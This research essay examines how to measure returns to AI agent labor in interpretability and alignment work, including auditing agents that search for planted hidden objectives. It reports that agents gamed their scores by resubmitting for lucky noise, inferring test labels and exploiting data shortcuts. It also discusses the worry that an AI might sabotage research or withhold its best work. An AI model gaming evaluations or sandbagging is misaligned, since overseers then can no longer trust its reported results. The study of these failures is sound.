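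Economists who estimate returns to research usually start from a law of motion that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil and colleagues write it as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research input, θ is a constant, and the left side is the growth rate of A. A one percent increase in research input raises that growth rate by λ percent, so λ corresponds to the labor elasticity when labor is the only input. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the long-run growth rate of technology divided by that of research input.

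An experiment that starts every agent from the same state holds A fixed, so it measures λ rather than r. Historical data rarely separate λ from β, because inputs and outputs tend to grow together. In the US productivity data that Erdil and colleagues examined, the two series had a correlation of 0.974. The 67 annual observations gave only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent ones would have. An experimenter avoids this problem by setting the hours.

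Another problem is deciding what to count as input. Erdil and colleagues point out that a measure of researchers can leave out better equipment or ideas from neighboring fields. It can also be too narrow or too broad. For computer chess, for example, the input might be the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. Spending is not a reliable substitute, because doubling a budget may raise wages or bring in less productive researchers. For agents, input could be measured in hours, tokens, attempts or dollars, which can grow at different rates. A token limit can also omit part of the input. On AuditBench, the agent's limit did not cover the second model that wrote prompts for it.

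The right output measure may be unknown too. Technology in the Jones law is usually a latent variable, which researchers infer from a model because they cannot observe it directly. Software efficiency also has many dimensions, so progress may be much greater on a narrow benchmark than on a broader one. Similarly, extra labor could improve detection of planted behaviors far more than detection of natural ones.

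Erdil and colleagues suggest that an input measure should, at minimum, explain the output better than assuming λ = 0 does. Many measures do not meet this standard. For US productivity, their test of λ = 0 gave a p-value of 0.13, so the data alone are only weak evidence that the number of researchers affects growth.

The remaining choice is the scale of the output. Given a measure X, technology could be X, log X or exp X. Erdil and colleagues choose the version for which exponential growth in research input should eventually produce exponential growth in output. In their chess example, they convert a gain of ΔE points in Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, into an efficiency factor of exp(ΔE/143). A program that improves from 3,000 to 3,100 points therefore doubles its efficiency, although its rating rises by only about 3 percent.

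A recovery rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. By this standard, the raw rate is a poor choice for A.

### One result on three scales

The numbers in this and the following examples are invented. Suppose ten times as much agent labor raises the recovery rate p from 10 to 40 percent.

| Measure of output | Before | After | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, p | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
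| Odds, p/(1 − p) | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| −ln(1 − p) | 0.105 | 0.511 | 0.69 |

Each scale matches a different idea of output. The rate is appropriate if each recovered behavior is worth the same. The odds grow without limit as the rate approaches 100 percent, so they put more weight on eliminating the last few failures. The third measure, −ln(1 − p), treats an audit as a series of independent chances to find the behavior. If every hour has the same chance of success, this measure is proportional to hours and its elasticity is 1. An elasticity of 0.69 means the added hours were less productive than independent attempts would have been.

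The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between teams. Suppose that with ten times the labor, one team's recovery rate goes from 10 to 20 percent and another's from 60 to 80 percent. The elasticities are 0.30 for the first team and 0.12 for the second if calculated on the rate, but 0.35 and 0.43 if calculated on the odds. A funder seeking the highest return to labor would choose the first team based on the rate and the second based on the odds.

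Explanation scores also have an arbitrary zero point. A detection score of 0.5 is what chance would produce. If four times the labor raises the score from 0.6 to 0.7, the elasticity is 0.11 when calculated on the score itself and 0.50 when calculated on the amount above chance. Simulation scores can be zero or negative, in which case their logarithm is undefined.

Cunningham and colleagues encounter the same issue with AI capabilities, where the size of an elasticity depends on how they scale the capability index. Their conclusions about feedback do not depend on that scale, because it cancels when they multiply the elasticities around a complete loop. When a score is the end of the chain, its scale remains in the result because there is no later elasticity to cancel it.

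Some comparisons avoid the problem. Erdil and colleagues describe studies that fix a level of performance and measure how the resources needed to reach it change. If a new tool lets agents reach a 40 percent recovery rate in 100 hours instead of 250, that remains true on all three scales. This result shows how much labor the tool saves, but not how much more research value 250 hours would bring than 100.

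### Scores near their maximum

When a score is near its ceiling, large improvements in the output barely change it. Suppose that every tenfold increase in labor doubles the output's value, V, and that the score is S = V/(1 + V), which cannot exceed 1.

| Labor | Value | Score | Elasticity of value since previous row | Elasticity of score since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | – | – |
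| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Returns to labor never fall in this example, but the score makes them appear to have nearly vanished. The elasticity of g is 1 − S, so at a score of 0.94 the measured elasticity is 6 percent of the true one. Noise also becomes a problem. A later doubling of value, from 32 to 64, would raise the score by 0.015, slightly less than the difference Chanin found necessary to distinguish two single runs of SAEBench's explanation test.

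*AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of AI research agents, models performance, P, with a curve of this kind. Its formula is P = 100 × h/(h + 1), where h grows with the logarithms of the number of agents and the running time. The odds, P/(100 − P), equal h, so they keep rising with added labor after P has nearly leveled off. However, the formula assumes that enough agents or time would eventually bring a perfect score.

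That assumption matters when researchers use the odds to correct for a ceiling. Suppose grading errors reduce every score in the table to 95 percent of its listed value. An analyst who assumes the maximum is 1 and calculates the odds will get an elasticity of 0.19 for the last tenfold increase instead of 0.30. Using harder tests is safer than correcting scores afterward, provided agents still pass sometimes, since a score stuck at its minimum is just as uninformative as one stuck at its maximum.

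### Keeping the best of several attempts

Labor can also raise a score without improving anything. Suppose an agent writes ten explanations of a feature, all equally good, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores contain random noise, the one it keeps will have scored highest only because of that noise.

The size of the effect follows from a standard result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give the expected highest of N independent draws from a normal distribution as

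μ + σa_N

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and a_N depends only on N. It is 0.564 for two draws, 1.539 for ten and 2.508 for a hundred. With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, keeping the best of ten raises the expected score by about 0.15.

| Explanations written | True quality of the one kept | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
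| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The apparent elasticity is 0.12 for the first tenfold increase in labor and 0.06 for the second, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns. The ceiling example also started at 0.12, and there the value of the output had really doubled. The shape of the curve therefore does not show whether the labor accomplished anything.

Usually the candidates do differ in quality, and then some of the gain is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true quality and ν that of the noise. If both are normal and independent of each other,

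gain in score = a_N × √(τ² + ν²)

gain in quality = [τ² / (τ² + ν²)] × gain in score

The fraction in brackets is the reliability of the score, which is the share of the score gain from selection that is also a gain in quality. If τ is 0.05 and ν is 0.1, the reliability is 20 percent. Keeping the highest-scoring of ten then raises the score by 0.17 and the quality by 0.03.

The relevant reliability is between explanations of the same feature. The intraclass correlations that van der Ben and colleagues measured compare different features, so they can't go directly into this formula.

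Scoring the winner again on fresh passages, as Choi and colleagues did, removes the noise but not a scorer's consistent preference for certain wording. Suppose that preference also has a standard deviation of 0.05. Choosing the best of ten candidates would then raise the first score by 0.19 and the score on fresh passages by 0.06. Only half of the 0.06 would come from better quality. Rescoring with an unrelated scorer, or with people, would remove more of the remaining error.

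Selection is much less of a problem when the score is itself the goal. Wang and colleagues study tasks such as writing fast programs and completing formal proofs, where a program can check every attempt. A proof that passes the check is valid regardless of how many attempts failed before it. They note that without such a check, choosing the best result would be a separate problem. Their normal model is only a rough guide when scores have a ceiling or many attempts fail. On 9 of 12 tasks, it predicted a best score for 100 agents higher than any agent had achieved.

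### Many attempts and one usable answer

Auditing agents can work in parallel. If each has a 10 percent chance of finding a planted behavior, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

But the developer receives ten reports, of which on average one is correct, and has to identify it. Picking a report at random would succeed only 10 percent of the time, the same as running a single agent.

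Suppose each report has a 10 percent chance of being correct, and a reviewer has time to check three and always recognizes a correct one. The chance that the three include a correct report is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, whether the agents write ten reports or a thousand, unless the three are selected by a method better than chance. A recovery rate that counts any correct report would rise from 65 percent to almost 100 percent over the same range. In this example, review time is the constraint, but an elasticity based on the recovery rate would make buying more agents look worthwhile.

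Real attempts are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Suppose the agents have a 20 percent chance of success on half of the targets and no chance on the rest. A single attempt still succeeds 10 percent of the time on average, but ten attempts succeed on only 45 percent of targets, and more attempts can never raise that above 50 percent. AuditBench's results resemble this case, since its default agent found some behaviors almost every time and others rarely.

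The labor input also includes whether agents work separately. Wang and colleagues found that ten teams of ten agents scored 8 to 30 percent higher than a single team of 100 on the four tasks where they compared the two arrangements. An elasticity estimated by adding members to one team would therefore differ from one estimated by adding teams, even for the same number of hours.

### Separating labor from compute

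When experimental compute stays fixed, the return to extra agent labor depends on how well labor can replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with a constant-elasticity production function. Research compute K and labor L combine into effective research effort:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

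In this formula, γ sets the importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, more careful planning by researchers can largely make up for fewer experiments. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

The rate of progress is proportional to F^λ, where λ is at most 1. A λ below 1 represents a parallelization penalty, or "stepping on toes" effect.

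The table below shows how the rate of progress changes when labor, compute or both increase tenfold from equal starting amounts, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7.

| σ | Ten times the labor | Measured labor elasticity | Ten times the labor and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 0.18 | 5.0 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 0.35 | 5.0 times |
| 2 | 2.8 times | 0.45 | 5.0 times |

An experiment that increased both inputs together would measure an elasticity of 0.70 in every row, so it would not show whether labor alone was useful. A very small increase in labor would not distinguish the rows either, because the labor elasticity is 0.35 in all three at the starting point. The differences appear only over a wide range of labor. With σ at 0.5, no amount of extra labor could raise the rate of progress by more than 62 percent.

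A fixed pool of chips causes the opposite error. Suppose a lab with a σ of 0.5 moves 80 percent of its experimental compute to running agents, which gives it 80 percent more agent labor. Its rate of progress falls by about half, and an analyst who looked only at labor would conclude that adding agents slows progress.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured compute directly, σ was 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute. When they measured it by the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that adding labor is useless without more experiments. The estimates differ because computing became cheaper relative to wages while experiments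 at the largest scale became more expensive.

The data are also weak. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Interpretability research has the same ambiguity, because a fixed amount of compute allows fewer experiments as the target models get larger.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to estimate elasticities without any score. If a lab divides its budget to get its research effort at the lowest cost, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of effort to that input. If such a lab spent 30 percent of its interpretability budget on agents, its elasticity of effort to agent labor would be 0.3. But if the lab does not know how productive its agents are, the share reflects only its beliefs about their productivity. The lab would also still need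 a measure of output to convert effort into research value.

The Jones law has a related weakness. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, point out that it sets no hard limit on how much research can happen at once. It predicts that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. An elasticity measured between 10 and 100 agents may therefore not apply to 100,000.

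### The condition for a substitute outcome

Medical researchers have long replaced the outcome they care about with one they can measure sooner. A trial of a drug for high blood pressure, for example, might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart disease. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a substitute outcome as a legitimate surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the substitute is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

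The main condition is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the true outcome. With labor as the treatment, a score as the surrogate and research value as the true outcome, this becomes

P(V | S, L) = P(V | S)

Added labor must affect value only through what the score measures. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four requirements based on Prentice's work. Adapted to audits, they are as follows.

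| Requirement in a clinical trial | Equivalent for audits |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true outcome | Extra hours change research value |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | Extra hours change the score |
| The true outcome depends on the surrogate | Reports with higher scores tend to be worth more |
| Given the surrogate, the true outcome does not depend on the treatment | Among reports with the same score, those that took more hours are worth neither more nor less |

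A correlation between score and value establishes only the third requirement. The fourth can fail in either direction. Among reports with the same score, those that took more labor will be worth less if agents used the extra hours to pad their lists of guesses, and more if they used them to discover real problems that nobody planted. Prentice gives a medical equivalent, in which cancer treatments affect survival other than through the tumor, for example through toxic side effects.

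A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice expects that blood pressure could work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a detection score might be adequate for comparing two explainers but not for comparing 10 hours of work with 1,000, because an agent that works longer has more opportunity to exploit the scorer.

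*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's condition as a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the working criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no outcomes. The definition also concerns only whether a treatment has an effect, not how large the effect is.

When the fourth requirement holds, however, researchers can estimate the size of the response by calibration. They have experts value a sample of reports at each score, then apply those values to the rest. Suppose successful reports are worth 3 units on average and unsuccessful ones 1 unit, because even a failed audit can contain useful observations. If ten times the labor raises the success rate from 20 to 60 percent, average value rises from 1.4 to 2.2 units. The elasticity of value is 0.20, compared with 0.48 for the success rate. The sample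 has to include reports from every level of labor, because these values would be wrong if successful reports were worth less when they took more hours.

### A design that could measure the response

Several researchers have proposed similar experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing both labor and experimental compute across teams, which they say would be cheaper with AI labor.

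*RSIGym* (2026) provides part of the software needed. It is an environment that gives a research agent a budget, charges each operation against it and stops the agent when the money runs out. But the single budget covers everything the agent does, so varying it measures the return to all resources together. Estimating a labor elasticity would require separate limits for running the agent and running its experiments.

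For audits, an experiment could work as follows. The quantities are illustrative.

1. **Targets.** Researchers plant 48 behaviors that no published benchmark contains, using several training methods, and add some models with nothing planted. The behaviors should be difficult enough that recovery rates stay well away from 0 and 100 percent.
2. **Inputs.** Each target with a planted behavior undergoes 12 audits, one for every combination of four levels of agent labor (1, 4, 16 and 64 hours) and three levels of experimental compute. Every audit starts from the same state, with the same model, tools and way of organizing the agents. The hours include any helper models.
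3. **Output.** Each audit produces one report with one main finding. If the agents write several candidates, they must choose among them within their budget, since choosing is part of the work.
4. **Score.** A judge that the agents could not consult grades the report without knowing how much labor went into it. Researchers also compare each report with the behaviors of other targets, to find out how often a guess matches by chance.
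5. **Value.** Experts who do not know the budgets assess a random sample of 200 reports, drawn from every level of labor and including both successes and failures. They judge whether each finding is true, whether it is new and whether a developer could act on it, and they record how long the checking took.
6. **Analysis.** Researchers publish the whole curve for each level of compute and calculate elasticities on the rate, the odds and −ln(1 − p). They then test whether hours still predict the experts' assessments among reports with the same score.

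The last test is whether the surrogate condition holds in the data. Prentice proposes the same check for breast cancer screening, testing whether screening still predicts deaths after accounting for who had an advanced diagnosis. A sample of 200 could detect a large violation but not rule out a small one. If the test fails, the elasticity has to come from the experts' assessments alone and will be less precise.

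The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of behaviors. Suppose the change in recovery rate between two levels of labor varies across behaviors with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The average change would then have a margin of error of about 10 points with 48 behaviors and about 18 points with AuditBench's 14.

The same design would work for explanations, with features in place of targets. The agents would work on one set of passages, and a different scorer would grade the final explanation on another set.

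*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a pessimistic view of what such experiments can settle in the next year or two, because current agents probably cannot do every part of AI research. Returns to their work will therefore diminish in a way that might not hold for later agents. This limits how far anyone should extrapolate the results, but a lab deciding how many current agents to run needs the elasticity for those agents.

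The 576 audits of planted behaviors would take 12,240 agent hours. They would cost about $49,000 at the $4 an hour in model charges that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported, plus the cost of experimental compute and of auditing the models with nothing planted. Expert assessments of the 200 reports would cost $60,000 if each report takes two hours and the experts earn the $150 an hour that the same researchers paid people.

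## Experiments that varied the amount of agent work

Researchers have run more copies of an agent, or given agents more rounds of revision or more hours, and recorded how a score changed. Most of these experiments also changed something besides the amount of labor, and few checked whether the score gains had any practical value.

### Ten investigators instead of one

Extra labor had its largest effect on an audit in the game where the target model has a hidden objective of scoring well with reward models. Anthropic reports that a single investigator agent found this objective in 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions. The success rate rose to 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and another agent pooled their findings. According to a reading-group summary of Anthropic's paper, the pooling agent started with ten randomly chosen reports, and each investigation took 3 to 8 hours.

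Pooling helped because a single agent tends to fixate on an early hypothesis and would spend most of any extra hours on it. Agents that start separately can settle on different hypotheses, and an agent that reads ten reports can compare their hypotheses before committing to one.

If ten independent investigations each had a 13 percent chance of success, there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The pooling agent succeeded much less often. Either the investigators often made the same mistakes, or the pooling agent often failed to recognize a correct report. More varied starting points would help with the first problem, and better judgment would help with the second.

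If the pooling agent worked about as long as one investigator, labor rose elevenfold, and the elasticity is 0.49 on the success rate and 0.66 on the odds. These are high returns, but they come from only two levels of labor and one target model. Anthropic had also used that model while developing the agent, and warns that the results may be unrepresentative for that reason. There is also no comparison of one agent with ten on an ordinary model, which would show the value of the extra work.

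Extra hours may improve results less when one agent works them than when two agents share them. Wang and colleagues measured this on a machine learning task scored automatically from 0 to 100. Doubling one agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Having two agents work together for 6 hours, which also totals 12 agent-hours, raised the average by 5.4 points.

With ten agents working 12 hours each, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 on average, and a team of ten that shared notes scored 79.0. The elasticity of score with respect to labor over this tenfold increase is 0.12 for the separate agents and 0.18 for the team. A single team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them.

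### More rounds on one explanation

The simplest way to add labor to feature explanation is to let an agent revise its first attempt. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had a language model agent explain a feature from its strongest activations and then revise the explanation up to four times. For each version, the agent wrote 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It measured the feature's activations on these texts, computed seven metrics, including detection and fuzzing, and used the metrics with the weakest results to guide the next revision.

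The researchers then ranked all the versions on the same seven metrics and counted how often a revised one came first.

| Model writing the explanations | Features | A revised version ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79 percent |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83 percent |

These rates are weaker evidence for revision than they appear, because a feature can have four revised versions and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revised version would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance. That figure would be lower for features with fewer revisions. The agent also wrote the test texts from the explanation being tested, so different versions were tested on different texts.

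Some of the improvement was real. For example, one explanation described "knowledge and understanding" expressions about technology and missed that the feature responds to informal French, but all of the revised versions mentioned French. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that improvements usually came within the first one or two rounds, which suggests that returns fall quickly. Measuring those returns would require comparing the original explanation with the final revision on passages that weren't used in revising it.

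*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that decides when to stop. It averaged 2.92 rounds per feature across 250 features and reached the ten-round limit on only 8. The agent's score for the feature's output side improved for 70 percent of features, while the lower of its two input scores improved for 35 percent and stayed the same for 64 percent. The same work can therefore produce a much larger measured return on one score than on another.

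This experiment can't measure the effect of an additional round. Difficult features probably receive more rounds, so a plot of final scores against rounds could make extra labor look harmful. An experimenter would need to assign the number of rounds at random to measure that effect.

### An agent against a one-pass baseline

Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent that designs its own experiments explains circuits better than a model that only reads the results of standard ones. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. One well-studied circuit in GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Given "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", it helps the model predict "Mary". Many of the circuit's components are attention heads, which copy information from one token to another.

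The researchers chose six circuits that people had already explained. For each component, Claude Opus 4.1 proposed three to five hypotheses, designed experiments, read the results and revised its ideas. It could write new prompts and replace a component's activations with those from a different prompt to see how the output changed. On average, the agent made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

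The one-pass baseline used the same model and kinds of experiment as the agent, but a fixed program ran the experiments on ten prompts, and Claude wrote its explanation after reading the results once. A judge, GPT-5, then tried to match each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent did about as well as the baseline.

The extra work may have added little. The baseline already had the results of standard experiments, and people had discovered these circuits with similar methods, so those results may have been enough to identify a component's role without follow-up experiments.

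The score may also have been too coarse to register an improvement. Each circuit had only two to seven published descriptions, so a vague explanation and a precise one could match the same description. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the most attention in only 42 percent of 150 ordinary passages. An agent that reported this could lose points for failing to match the published label, even though its explanation was more accurate. The agent also checked whether heads behaved the same way with new verbs and new kinds of sentence, but these checks did not count toward the score.

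Claude may also have remembered the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without providing experimental results, it listed the circuit's heads and their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering this circuit. For another circuit, Claude guessed a mechanism close to the published one. If a model can recall or guess an answer, more experiments will not improve its score.

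To test how much memory mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results for the indirect-object circuit. Both systems kept most of their accuracy until noise made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, then got much worse, so Claude was using the results at least partly. Its accuracy at moderate noise levels could come from memory or from patterns still visible in the results.

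All three explanations could be partly true, and the comparison cannot separate them. An elasticity of zero calculated from the comparison would reflect the combined effects of the agent, the grading and the choice of circuits.

### Grading by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues proposed a replacement score that does not need published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers separately swapped the weights that determine where a head looks (its KQ circuit) and those that determine what it copies (its OV circuit). They defined the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

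distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It is zero if the swap changes nothing.

Both systems had sorted the heads into groups that supposedly share a function. The researchers graded the groups with the silhouette score, a standard measure of clustering. For one head, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

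where a is the head's average distance from the rest of its own group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
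| Indirect objects, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups scored higher than the baseline's on two circuits and lower on three, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The agent and the baseline therefore still tie when the grading does not depend on agreement with earlier researchers, which makes it somewhat more likely that the additional work really added little.

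But the new score measures only the quality of the groups. An agent could group the heads correctly and describe their function wrongly, and groups it remembered from a paper would score as well as groups it discovered. Haklay and colleagues call the score a proof of concept.

### Circuits with known programs

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem of memorization with a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench. It contains 84 small models built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, with 163 components whose roles follow from the program. It leaves out the indirect-object tasks because agents might remember the answers.

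The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to a limit of three. The paper compares the full procedure with versions that lack a stage, but it does not report accuracy for different limits. The table shows how often the agent correctly described what the whole circuit does.

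| Model running the agent | Full procedure | No observation | No testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 percent | 59 percent | 60 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 percent | 57 percent | 65 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 25 percent | 23 percent | 24 percent |

The full procedure did better in all eight comparisons, although with 84 circuits, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Unlike Haklay and colleagues' result, this suggests that an agent's own experiments can improve its explanations. Removing a stage changes the kind of work as well as the amount, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of adding labor.

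The benefit also depended on whether the agent could carry out the extra work. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's tests the soundest in the sample they rated. But only 52 percent of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93 percent for Claude, and it gained little from the testing stage. Giving such an agent more hours might mostly produce more failed code.

The score is also a poor measure of the work behind an answer. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed stages. It described the circuits' tasks as accurately as HyVE did with the same underlying model, at 77 percent. It intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. HyVE scored higher on the roles of individual components,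 which are harder to guess from examples.

Performance on the benchmark also failed to predict performance on a circuit that arose naturally. Gemini had produced the best descriptions on the benchmark, but on ten components of an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, human raters judged only one of its descriptions correct, compared with eight of Claude's and six of GPT-5.4's. Ten components are too few to rank the agents reliably.

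### Eight hundred hours on one score

A much larger experiment comes from outside interpretability. Wen and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model provides the training labels for a stronger one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

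If the teacher's accuracy is 60 percent, a student trained on correct labels reaches 80 percent, and a student trained on the teacher's labels reaches 75 percent, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a chat dataset. Wen and colleagues then had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work for five days, 800 hours in total, and the agents reached 0.97. The agents could invent methods, run their own training experiments, and share code and findings.

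The workers and the kind of work changed along with the hours, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 does not measure the return to added labor. The agents' own progress over time is closer to a labor curve, but they kept using computing power for experiments, so it reflects the return to both labor and computing power.

A comparison with nine agents in each condition isolates the effect of organization. In one, all the agents received the same open-ended task. In the other, each also received a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without separate directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Agents with separate directions reached 0.97.

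A few words of instruction to each agent therefore made a difference of almost 0.3. An elasticity estimated from the agents without directions would have understated what the same number of agents could achieve. More detailed instructions were not better, though, as agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps in development runs did worse than agents free to choose their own.

### What carried over from the score

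Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods worked on new datasets, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code.

The researchers also used a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. Performance improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they extracted too weak a signal from the larger model, and they tried only one method, so the others might still be useful. But the trial gives no evidence that the large gain in score produced value at that scale.

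Some of the gain on the original score may also not have been real progress. Agents could submit solutions for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them feedback from the test data. Some retried random variations and kept the lucky ones, some found patterns in the data that revealed answers without the teacher's help, and some used changes in the score to infer the test labels. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours.

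The researchers had worked hard to make all three datasets difficult to game, but the agents found so many shortcuts on math and code that only the chat data was suitable for the main experiment. Explanation scores would be easier to game. On stored fuzzing tests, a rule based only on the position of the marks outscored language models that read the explanations. An agent with hundreds of hours and access to the scorer might well find that rule.

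### A follow-up with independent tests

Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up with more checks on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods that each got about 30 minutes on one GPU. This fixed the compute per attempt, but total compute still grew with the number of attempts.

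For each failure, the agents optimized a combined score on three to five benchmarks. A score of 0 percent meant no improvement on the original model, and 100 percent meant perfect performance on every benchmark. The best methods reached 82 percent for deception after 163 attempts but only 26 percent for sycophancy after 221. Returns to the same kind of labor can evidently differ greatly between problems.

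The top method also beat the original model for all ten failures on another benchmark, which the agents never saw. Results from audits with Petri, the automated tester, improved as the optimized score rose. Comparing a rising score with a measure the agents were not optimizing comes close to the check that labor experiments on explanations and audits lack, although Petri's scores are also automatic. The improvement did not generalize when agents optimized only one benchmark.

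Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours for each. On the seven failures with human ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. This comparison favors the agents, because they kept the best of roughly 150 noisy results, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. But when 30 new runs started from human ideas, they did no better than 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction.

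Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

### Better metrics or better judgment

Wen and colleagues expect evaluation to become the bottleneck in alignment research, partly because of their results. Their agents succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail, which suggests that running many experiments can partly replace an expert's sense of what will work. Understanding and verifying the agents' solutions also took the researchers far less time than inventing them would have.

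In the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Joe Carlsmith worries more about research that no metric can grade. Carlsmith separates work that aims to raise a clear number from ordinary science, where people judge whether a hypothesis fits the data, and from conceptual research, which they can evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Conceptual research is the hardest to automate safely because people have a poor record of agreeing on such questions. An AI that was secretly working against its overseers could also sabotage its research or withhold its best work, so evaluation would have to meet a higher standard.

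Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, and expects it to produce better ways of evaluating the rest of alignment research. Under this classification, explaining a feature or auditing a model is mostly ordinary science. Using simulation scores and recovery rates turns that work into raising a number, which is easy to automate, but leaves open whether the number matches a scientist's judgment.

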